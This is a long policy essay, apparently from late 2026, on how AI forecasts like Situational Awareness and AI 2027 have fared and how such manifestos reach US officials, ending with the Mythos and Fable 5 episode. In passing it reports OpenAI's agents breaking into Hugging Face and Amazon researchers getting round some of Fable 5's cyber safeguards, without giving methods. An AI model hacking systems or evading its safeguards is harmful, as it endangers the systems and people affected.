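In 2026 the pace probably picked up. One of the graders, replying to a reader at Second Thoughts, wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were now about on track. The scenario implies that by the end of 2026, models should succeed four times out of five on coding tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. In August 2025, GPT-5 could handle tasks of two hours and 17 minutes by METR's easier standard, which requires success only half the time.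 Going from there to 120 hours by December 2026 would take nearly six doublings, or one about every three months. The AI Security Institute had estimated a slower rate for cyber tasks, one doubling every 4.7 months, before its tests became too easy for the newest models. The tasks in current tests are too short to show whether the scenario is ahead of events or roughly on time.

How much AI speeds up AI research matters most for the takeoff and is the hardest thing to measure. In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In METR's randomized trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed, though they work for an AI company. Even if they are right, research as a whole speeds up much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's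 time, doubling its speed makes the whole job only 1.33 times as fast.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which describes its data in *When AI builds itself*, wrote of AI that builds its own successor, "We are not there yet." Three months later Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, since AI may do more and more of the work without doing all of it, but neither comes from an independent observer.

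Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 has a year left, but one of his more specific predictions has already come true. He wrote that models in 2024 could think coherently for only hundreds of tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human work, and predicted that developers would extend this to millions, equivalent to months. In the British tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress near its limit of 100 million tokens.

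Taken literally, his table equating tokens with human working time greatly overstated what a model could do with a given number of tokens. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, 100 million tokens would be about eight years of full-time work, but the model was using them on an attack that takes a person an estimated 20 hours. Part of the gap arises because an agent rereads the same material many times, and those tokens count toward the total.

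The skeptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027, AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. The first prediction could still come true, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 already cast doubt on the second.

### How the political forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner has a weaker record on politics, partly because he made bolder claims about it.

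| Forecast in *The Project* | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own | Partly right: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which isn't critical infrastructure |
| A somber mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 | Partly right: officials imposed export controls and a review of new models, but Trump also promised not to hold AI back |
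| Leading companies "voluntarily" merge into a national effort | Wrong so far: they remain fierce competitors |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Wrong so far: private companies are paying for most of it |
| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Too early to say |

He was right that the national security agencies would get involved, as the NSA did under the June 2026 order. He also predicted that the government would act late and bluntly, as it had with Covid. The export controls on Anthropic's models fit that description fairly well.

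But the government still relies mostly on voluntary cooperation and has shown little sign of taking over a lab. The Genesis Mission is a science program, not an attempt to build AGI. So far, the critic who accepted Aschenbrenner's technical premises but rejected his political conclusion has been more accurate on this point.

*AI 2027* made a related mistake about the industry. In the story, one company is so far ahead that a few people can decide whether the world slows down. In reality, the top companies are at most two months apart, so a company that stopped alone would soon lose its lead, and its decision would have much less effect. The "Slowdown" ending therefore requires an agreement among competitors, which Larsen and Amodei both proposed in 2026.

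AI capabilities are easier to forecast than politics because they follow trends. Computing power and the length of tasks AI can complete have grown fairly steadily for years, so someone who extends those trends will often be roughly right about what AI will be able to do, but usually wrong about when. Politics has no comparable trend, and whether Washington takes over an AI laboratory may depend on an election, an accident or one official's temperament. If a manifesto was right about coding agents, officials therefore have only slightly more reason to believe its chapter on China.

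Nobody can yet grade the claims with the largest consequences. Superintelligence hasn't been built, so nobody knows how quickly it would follow AGI or whether it would win a war. Amodei's warning about the internet has a deadline between March and September 2027, but it concerns what a swarm could do, so it could still be right if nothing happens by then. Nobody can grade the claim that a model is safe, either. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that calling a model "aligned" is only a claim until there are better methods to measure it.

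## How a manifesto reaches an official, and what it changes

An official may read a manifesto in full, but is more likely to hear its author on a podcast, read about its argument in a newspaper column or get a page of notes from an aide. Each of these conveys only part of the text. A predicted date or the name of a rival country is easier to repeat than the author's doubts, which usually take longer to explain.

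### From the author to the official

Fortune (2025) compares *Situational Awareness* to the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Kennan worked for the State Department, so his telegram went straight to people who made policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* on a website and depended on others to pass it on. He promoted it in a four-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By October 2025 he was also talking privately with policymakers.

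Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials circulated the essay among themselves, but doesn't name any of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, predicted when he read it that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide that it required action.

A longtime specialist in AI governance told Fortune that the ideas in *Situational Awareness* were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories, and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well for outsiders. An official who heard in a company briefing that AGI was close, and then read the same thing in the essay, could easily count them as two independent sources and give the essay too much weight, when both drew on the same few hundred people in San Francisco.

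Aschenbrenner's investment firm also helps spread his ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change" that would give him a credible voice in finance. The fund had more than $1.5 billion by the fall of 2025 and gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year. When a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed investors in January 2025, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." The returns of Aschenbrenner's fund are some evidence that he understands the demand for chips and electricity. They are much weaker evidence on whether superintelligence would win a war, but an official who comes from finance may trust him on both.

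*AI 2027* spread partly through Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on his podcast in May 2025. The edited transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), opens with Douthat asking when Skynet, the AI of the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational. Its headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", makes the scenario sound even more like a firm prediction than the title *AI 2027* does.

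At two minutes a page, *Situational Awareness* takes five and a half hours to read, so a Cabinet secretary will probably get a short summary from an aide. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends on several claims that all have to be true. An aide who writes "AGI by 2027, China close behind" keeps the conclusion but leaves out the reasoning that a skeptic would want to examine. A good aide can improve on the original by adding the strongest objections or the author's record on earlier forecasts. These memos rarely become public, so of all the ways a manifesto reaches an official, this is the hardest to study.

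Think tanks turn forecasts into proposals that officials can act on. For example, they can draw on a 165-page essay to draft legislation that a member of Congress can introduce. By the time such a proposal reaches a committee, its supporters may present the forecast behind it as settled and discuss only the details.

### The dispute over fellowships

Fellows are temporary aides with outside funding. A nonprofit recruits people with technical knowledge and places them in congressional offices or federal agencies, which pay little or nothing for their help. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz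 and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is one of the largest donors to research on catastrophic risks from AI.

Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward speculative dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination by algorithms. They also suspected that licensing rules, which people worried about catastrophe often favor, would benefit the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

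Horizon's defenders answered that the program is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions, and that its donors don't decide where fellows work. The host offices choose and supervise their fellows. Outside groups had also been placing experts in government for decades, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Congress has few technical experts of its own.

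Technology companies also paid for fellows, alongside donors worried about AI. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the AAAS. The objection that private money shouldn't pay for congressional expertise applies at least as strongly to these fellows as to Horizon's, because the companies funding them would have to obey the resulting laws.

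The defenders are right that a program can be useful without its donor giving orders, but the critics have a good point about selection. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to apply for an AI fellowship, and a foundation with the same worry is more likely to fund one. An honest fellow can therefore still choose to give a senator *AI 2027* rather than a paper on hiring algorithms.

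It is unclear how much this changes lawmakers' votes. Offices that already care about AI are the most likely to request a fellow, so their later interest in AI bills is weak evidence that the fellow influenced them. A fair test would compare them with similar offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one. Collin Burns's four days at CAISI suggest that an association with this network could also weaken a person's influence after Trump returned to office.

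### Vance reads *AI 2027*

A text can change what an official believes, supply words for an existing belief, or serve as a convenient citation for a decision made for other reasons. Showing that a belief changed requires evidence of what the official thought before reading the text. A borrowed phrase or analogy is better evidence that the text supplied words than that it changed a belief. A citation alone shows only that the official expected the source to impress someone.

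The best-documented reader is Vice President JD Vance. Douthat's interview with him, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), was released on May 21, six days after the interview with Kokotajlo. Vance hadn't listened to that podcast, but he volunteered, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but Douthat had just mentioned his previous guest's prophecies of "AI-driven doom", so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, which was then less than two months old. He didn't say who had given it to him.

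Vance plainly hadn't accepted the manifesto's timetable. When Douthat asked whether AI would bring a profound economic revolution during Trump's term, Vance compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left the country with more bank tellers than before. He thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and work better hours. Douthat pointed out that this was slow compared with current predictions, and Vance agreed.

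Vance was gloomier about everything else. He worried that teenagers would prefer chatbots to one another, and that "we could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity". The scenario includes hacking among its dangers, but officials were hearing about it from many people. His worry about teenagers fits better with his long-standing interest in marriage and family life than with anything Kokotajlo had written.

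Douthat's last question on the subject was whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. The same fear drives the "Race" ending of *AI 2027*. If Vance took a lesson from the story, it may have been that pausing is too dangerous if China doesn't pause too, which is the reasoning the story was meant to warn him against.

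Some readers were encouraged anyway, because Vance treated a pause as a real question. Zvi, in *AI #117*, called his remarks a surprise "in a good way". They were milder than his speech in Paris that February, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *AI 2027* came out between the two occasions, so it could have had some influence.

The setting could explain the difference just as well. In Paris, Vance was trying to discourage foreign governments from regulating American companies. In Rome, he was having a long conversation with a fellow Catholic conservative, and the interviewer brought up the dangers. Vance's answer about China was also standard in Washington long before Kokotajlo's scenario. The interview is strong evidence that Vance read *AI 2027* and decent evidence that he took it seriously, but it doesn't show that he changed his mind. He seems to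 have done that more visibly in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Vance's name has become part of the scenario's publicity. Rodriguez and Cox introduced a 2026 interview about its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by describing *AI 2027* as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". This is accurate, but a new reader could think Vance had endorsed the scenario. The sequel describes a verified deal between the United States and China, which would directly answer the objection Vance raised in Rome if inspectors could make it work.

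### Readers near the president, and an official who reached the same view

Ivanka Trump praised *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024. She had been a White House adviser in her father's first term but held no office by then, and Fortune doesn't report her discussing the essay with him. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* had a "gut instinct" that her post might have mattered more than a congressional commission's endorsement, reasoning that Trump thinks in terms of personal loyalty. The idea is reasonable, but the commenter offered no evidence that Trump had noticed the post. Trump's later decisions on chip exports went against the essay's advice.

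Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, reached a similar view from inside the government. In March 2025, two months after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's second term. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit these systems. Klein wrote that people from the laboratories and the government had been coming to him for months to say AGI was near.

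In this case an official passed the forecast to a columnist, the reverse of the usual direction. The case also weakens any claim that manifestos were necessary. Buchanan didn't need Aschenbrenner to extend the trend for him. He had followed AI closely for years as an academic, and once he joined the White House he could talk to the companies and see how quickly their models were improving.

Buchanan's view isn't fully independent of the industry, though, because much of what he saw came from the companies. The interview is good evidence that concern about near-term AGI had reached the White House before Trump returned to office, but only modest evidence that the concern was correct. His later job at Anthropic gives critics another reason to discount his opinion, although he expressed it before taking the job.

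### A "Manhattan Project-like" program

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made the proposal most like a manifesto's. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommends a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest supply priority, for items the project needs.

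Dean Ball, a policy analyst, explained in *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* (2024) that this would put the government first in line for every AI processor Nvidia sells and for everything else the project required, including electrical transformers. The government couldn't seize a company's property, but it would have nearly as much power over the industry as in a wartime command economy.

*Situational Awareness* could plausibly have influenced the proposal, which came five months later and combined the same historical analogy with the same goal. But the recommendation has no endnote, so the Commission left no public record of where it got the idea. The Commission said the chapter drew on a hearing, consultations with experts and open sources. The hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), took place on February 1, four months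 before Aschenbrenner published, so any influence from the essay must have come later, perhaps through the experts or a commissioner.

Ball thought the recommendation read like an insertion. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the roughly 800-page report, even though it had a detailed section on AI. He tentatively concluded that some of the authors had floated the idea to see how the public would react. He also found some of the wording odd, quoting a phrase about systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds". The published chapter has "surpass", which weakens that part of his evidence.

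One possible source is Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who gave the opening statement at the February hearing. He told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter describes China's ambition to lead the world in AI and its spending on chips and data centers, which isn't the same as racing to build AGI. Helberg also advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Karp had compared AI weapons to the atomic bomb in a July 2023 New York Times essay, so Helberg could have had the analogy in mind without reading *Situational Awareness*.

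The proposal also differs from Aschenbrenner's in content. He wanted a government project largely for security and safety, but the Commission's two specific requests concern money and supplies, and neither would make a laboratory more secure. The chapter also refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, so whoever wrote it probably didn't read technical forecasts closely. If the essay did reach the Commission, the Commission took up more of its argument about a race than its precautions.

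Aaronson had voiced a similar worry to Fortune, saying that accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, were gaining power in Washington. Even if Aschenbrenner didn't share their view, Aaronson said, "his essay will be used by people who do".

Ball also listed questions that the Commission hadn't tried to answer. Would the government merge the leading companies, and who would choose between their technical approaches? Could the companies' many foreign employees join the project? How would it proceed while the government was trying to break up Google? He also doubted the analogy, because AGI might turn out to be less like a handful of bombs than like electricity or the computer, which support almost everything a military does.

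Congress didn't create the program, but according to Dubach, the November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission used explicit Manhattan Project language. The public record shows at most that Aschenbrenner helped popularize a comparison others were already making.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a year after *Situational Awareness* and three months after *AI 2027*. Ball had joined the White House science office that April and helped draft the plan. He had engaged with Aschenbrenner's argument, since his criticism of the Commission discusses *Situational Awareness* by name.

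Ball's presence makes the plan an unusually good test of whether knowing a manifesto leads an official to adopt it. The plan contains no government AGI project, but it includes measures Aschenbrenner would welcome, such as faster permits for data centers and power plants, better protection against spies, and government tests of the national security risks of frontier models.

All of these measures had other supporters. Technology companies wanted the permits whether or not AGI was near, and CAISI was already testing models. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, so almost any sentence in it matches something that someone had requested. An essay may have helped some officials see why the measures were urgent, but its influence would be hard to distinguish from everyone else's. The clearest evidence concerns the manifesto's main proposal, which the drafters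 left out and which a well-informed reader had considered and found unconvincing.

### Chips for the Gulf

The sale of advanced chips to the Gulf states is a better test of the essay's influence because Aschenbrenner took a clear position on it that the government could accept or reject. He asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" and argued that the largest AI data centers had to be in the United States or allied democracies, because an authoritarian host could steal the models or seize the machines.

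In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden regulation that would have capped chip exports to most countries. The same month it agreed to very large chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Zvi thought the agreement could be anything from reasonable to "civilizational suicide", depending on the security arrangements. He wrote this the week an interview came out in which Vice President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, and the administration was defending the deal at about the same time.

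Dubach reports that in November 2025 the administration authorized 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. A data center complex called Stargate UAE was due to open its first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. That is only 4 percent of the five gigawatts its developers plan, so the government still has time to restrict later shipments.

Aschenbrenner clearly lost this argument, perhaps because officials never considered his objection or thought AGI too distant to worry about. Or they may have accepted his premise that computing power will decide which countries lead, and drawn the opposite conclusion. David Sacks argued that Gulf states which couldn't buy American chips would eventually buy Chinese ones, and that the United States would be stronger if the world's AI ran on American technology. An official who believes AI will be decisive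 in the competition with China could therefore support selling chips to the UAE or oppose it.

Commerce said the two companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements. These address part of what Aschenbrenner feared, but export officials routinely attach such conditions and had done so before he wrote. Money is a simpler explanation for the decision itself, as with the H200 sales to China, because the Gulf governments were promising enormous investments in the United States. His essay was well known and the president's daughter had praised it, but it doesn't seem to have done much to counter the appeal of that money.

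### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can test how messages affect officials by randomly assigning different messages to a large number of them and comparing their responses, though nobody can find out what Vance would have said in Rome if he had never read *AI 2027*. Two political scientists at Purdue University ran the only such experiment on AI in this literature, before ChatGPT was released. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices.

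The email had six versions. Some told a story about AI, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control version only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasized technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions two of the stories, one about the growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar in December 2021. An email counted as a success if anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

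Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (a hypothetical figure), about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective because the difference is small. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition.

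The result is only somewhat encouraging for people who write vivid scenarios. A click shows interest but not agreement, and it may have come from an aide. A short email about a real arrest is also very different from a long story about 2027, which a skeptical legislator could dismiss as fiction. And the experiment took place when few legislators had used a chatbot. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more responsive, so the same emails might get fewer clicks now that almost every legislature has debated AI.

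More professional legislatures, with longer sessions and more staff, also engaged more. Congress has far more staff than any state legislature, which might make it a better audience, but it also gets far more mail.

Similar experiments on other subjects partly fill the gap. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers. Personal stories seemed to help get the recipients' attention. But the researchers had picked these recipients, whom they called "legislative champions", because they already worked on the issue. The trials therefore can't show whether a story would interest someone who didn't care about the issue, and many members of Congress didn't care about AI before 2023.

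Adam Zelizer's experiment is closer to an author briefing an official in person. He worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He briefed each one on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16 real bills. About 19 legislators were therefore briefed on each bill, and Zelizer could compare their positions with those of colleagues who weren't. According to the formal paper, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018), theories of lobbying assume that information changes legislators' support for a bill, but there had been little direct evidence for this.

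The Niskanen Center reads the experiment optimistically, as showing that lawmakers respond to expertise. The experiment is more relevant to policy than a count of clicks because it measured legislators' positions on a bill. But most state bills get little attention, and a legislator who knows nothing about one may be glad to follow a well-prepared visitor's advice. By 2026, AI was a campaign issue with well-funded groups on both sides. A single briefing would probably move fewer legislators on such an issue, especially if their party had already taken a position.

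Legislators' willingness to listen may also depend on who is speaking. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that early AI policy looked bipartisan and legislators often deferred to nonpartisan experts, but partisanship was growing. The sample is less than 2 percent of the country's roughly 7,300 state legislators, and those who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. If the trend is real, a manifesto's effect will depend increasingly on its author's politics. For example, a Republican who sees Anthropic as a company of former Biden advisers may not read Dario Amodei's next essay.

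## Anthropic's Mythos and the change of mind among senior officials, April to July 2026

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In April 2026 he told the heads of the largest AI companies that new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments couldn't cope with the cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became alarmed at about the same time. By early June the president had signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models.

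The officials were worried about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 but didn't release to the public. Anthropic was among the companies in the weakest position to persuade this administration.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks*, but Amodei refused.

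Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and posted that his administration "will not do business with them again!" Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before put on an American business. The label barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon.

After Anthropic sued, federal judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of Trump's directive in March (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). In the week of the Mythos announcement, an appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's designation. OpenAI and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes in classified settings, though both claimed their agreements respected the two limits Anthropic had asked for.

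An official who wanted to ignore a warning from Anthropic therefore had several excuses. The company was suing the government, the president had publicly banned it, and David Sacks had been accusing it of fear-mongering since October.

### The call, the release and the bank meeting

Anthropic discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before releasing it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A White House briefing on the latest models helped to alarm Vance, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The Journal doesn't identify who gave the briefing.

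Vance then told several chief executives on a conference call, "We all need to work together on this." Published accounts differ on the date of the call and who took part. CNA's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* relays a CNBC report that puts the call before the release, while TheWrap puts it afterwards.

| Account | Date of the call | Executives named | Officials named |
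|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, relayed by CNA | A week before the release | Amodei, Altman, Pichai, Nadella and the heads of two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike | Vance and Bessent |
| Wall Street Journal, carried by Mint | April, after the White House briefing | Amodei, Altman, Pichai, Nadella and Musk | Vance, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross |
| TheWrap | April, after Mythos appeared, in the week of a report that unauthorized users had reached it | Amodei, Altman, Pichai, Nadella and Musk | Vance |

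A single call in the first days of April would fit the first two accounts, if "a week before" is approximate. The Journal's list of executives may also be incomplete. TheWrap relied on other outlets, so its date is the least reliable of the three. The Journal describes the April call as a rare occasion for officials to speak to so many technology executives at once, which makes two separate calls less likely, though still possible.

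If the call came first, Vance was alarmed before any outside tester had published a result. If it came later in April, he could also have known about the British tests and the unauthorized users, who got in through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial companies and then, in consultation with US security agencies, to about 40 more software companies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The companies in this program, Project Glasswing, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

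On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of some of the country's largest banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were invited. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan couldn't attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner.

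Bessent later called the meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed, according to Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*. He had a point, since many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry event. But officials arranged the meeting at short notice for the day Anthropic announced the model, so they almost certainly knew about the announcement in advance.

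None of the examples Anthropic published involved an attack on a bank's own systems. In the closest example, Mythos compromised a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. It was reasonable to infer from the model's general skill that it posed a danger to the financial system, but nobody had demonstrated that danger.

Three days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". He made the restriction sound like an agreement with the government, while Anthropic had presented it as its own precaution. Both could be accurate, because the company and the government had been talking before the release.

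On April 17 Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, at the White House. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* cites a Trump adviser who said Wiles would hear Amodei out and work out how much of what he said was nonsense. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting, which they later called productive. One US official complained that Anthropic was succeeding in using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government." Another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models.

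### What the officials had seen

The senior officials who changed their tone had mostly heard about Mythos from other people.

| Who | What is known to have reached them by July | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vance | The White House briefing and the call with executives | A government summary and company claims |
| Bessent | Banks' fears, the Vance call, the meeting with Amodei and, in June, a call from Amazon's chief executive | Claims from companies with something at stake |
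| Wiles | The meeting with Amodei and internal meetings | Company claims and colleagues' summaries |
| Cairncross | The Vance call and, in June, technical discussions with Anthropic | Company claims, then specialists' findings |
| Staff at the NSA and CISA | The model itself | Hands-on use and testing |

The press accounts of the April meetings don't describe Vance, Bessent or Wiles watching Mythos work or reading a test report. The White House briefing may have included results from government testers, but it could equally have repeated what Anthropic had told officials. A vice president who hears a company's claim from government staff may take it for the government's own finding.

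Some of the company's claims were easy to check later. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months. By early May OpenAI had previewed a cyber model that its spokeswoman described as similarly capable. The British results for GPT-5.5 also supported Clark's prediction. A competitor would have been unlikely to reproduce the danger so soon if Anthropic had invented or badly exaggerated it.

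Bessent repeated this point in public on May 3, when he described Mythos as "a step change in the power of one large language model" and said other companies would follow, according to Penley's *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks* (2026).

### Agencies that had the model and agencies that waited

By mid-April CISA and parts of the intelligence community were testing Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and the Treasury wanted it too. Later that month the NSA was using it, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, which gives no details of what the agency did with it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a security risk.

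The White House began drafting guidance to let other agencies get around that label. One source called it a way to "save face and bring em back in". Officials invited companies to read through possible versions, but progress was slow. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that on June 10, two months after the release, technology leaders at the agencies still had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. If the model was as good as officials feared, agencies were missing a chance to use it to find their own weaknesses.

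The White House had also asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes Logan Graham, who runs Glasswing at Anthropic, as saying that a lack of computing power had never limited the rollout.

Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). The two men also disagreed about who was responsible for what. Cairncross's office proposed a large new center under the director of national intelligence to evaluate models, and the Commerce Department, which already had CAISI, opposed it. One person described the quarrel to the Washington Post as a "knife fight".

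Hassett made matters worse in early May by comparing the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Allies of the administration protested, and the White House said he had been taken out of context. Trump then put off signing the order until June.

### How Amazon's finding became an export ban

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers soon found a way around some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the workaround, and the White House sent him to Bessent.

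Accounts differ on why Jassy raised the subject. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned it on a call that officials had scheduled about something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering a government request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). If officials had asked for feedback, they may have doubted Fable before they heard from Jassy.

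Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied many of its chips, so it stood to lose if the government took Anthropic's best models off the market. That makes its warning more believable than the same warning from a competitor. But Jassy may not have expected such a harsh response. If he thought Anthropic would simply fix the flaw, he risked little by speaking up. Amazon also sells cloud services to the government, which gave it a reason to appear vigilant.

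Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. Officials also needed to know whether someone who got around Fable's safeguards could do more damage than someone using a model already on sale. Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

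Katie Moussouris, a security expert, denied that the researchers had found a jailbreak and called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Unlike most commentators, she had read Amazon's report, but Anthropic had chosen her to review it.

Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt that they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. The NSA has the expertise to judge such a finding, but it wasn't neutral. It had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize.

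The NSA's reasons concerned who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when the government asked. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that such suspicions were part of the reason for the June restriction. An Anthropic spokesperson, however, said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed Fable with the company.

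At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, which relays Axios's reporting. The article doesn't name them. If each had tested Fable itself, the government's case was much stronger than it would have been with Amazon's report alone, but they added very little if they were competitors or were only passing on what they had heard about Amazon's result.

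On Friday, June 12, Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and others met to decide what to do, and Amodei then spoke to senior officials on three calls. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than one that would defeat all of Fable's safeguards. Officials failed to persuade him to withdraw the model. They also accused him of being at a wellness retreat when they first tried to reach him, which Anthropic called "absolutely false".

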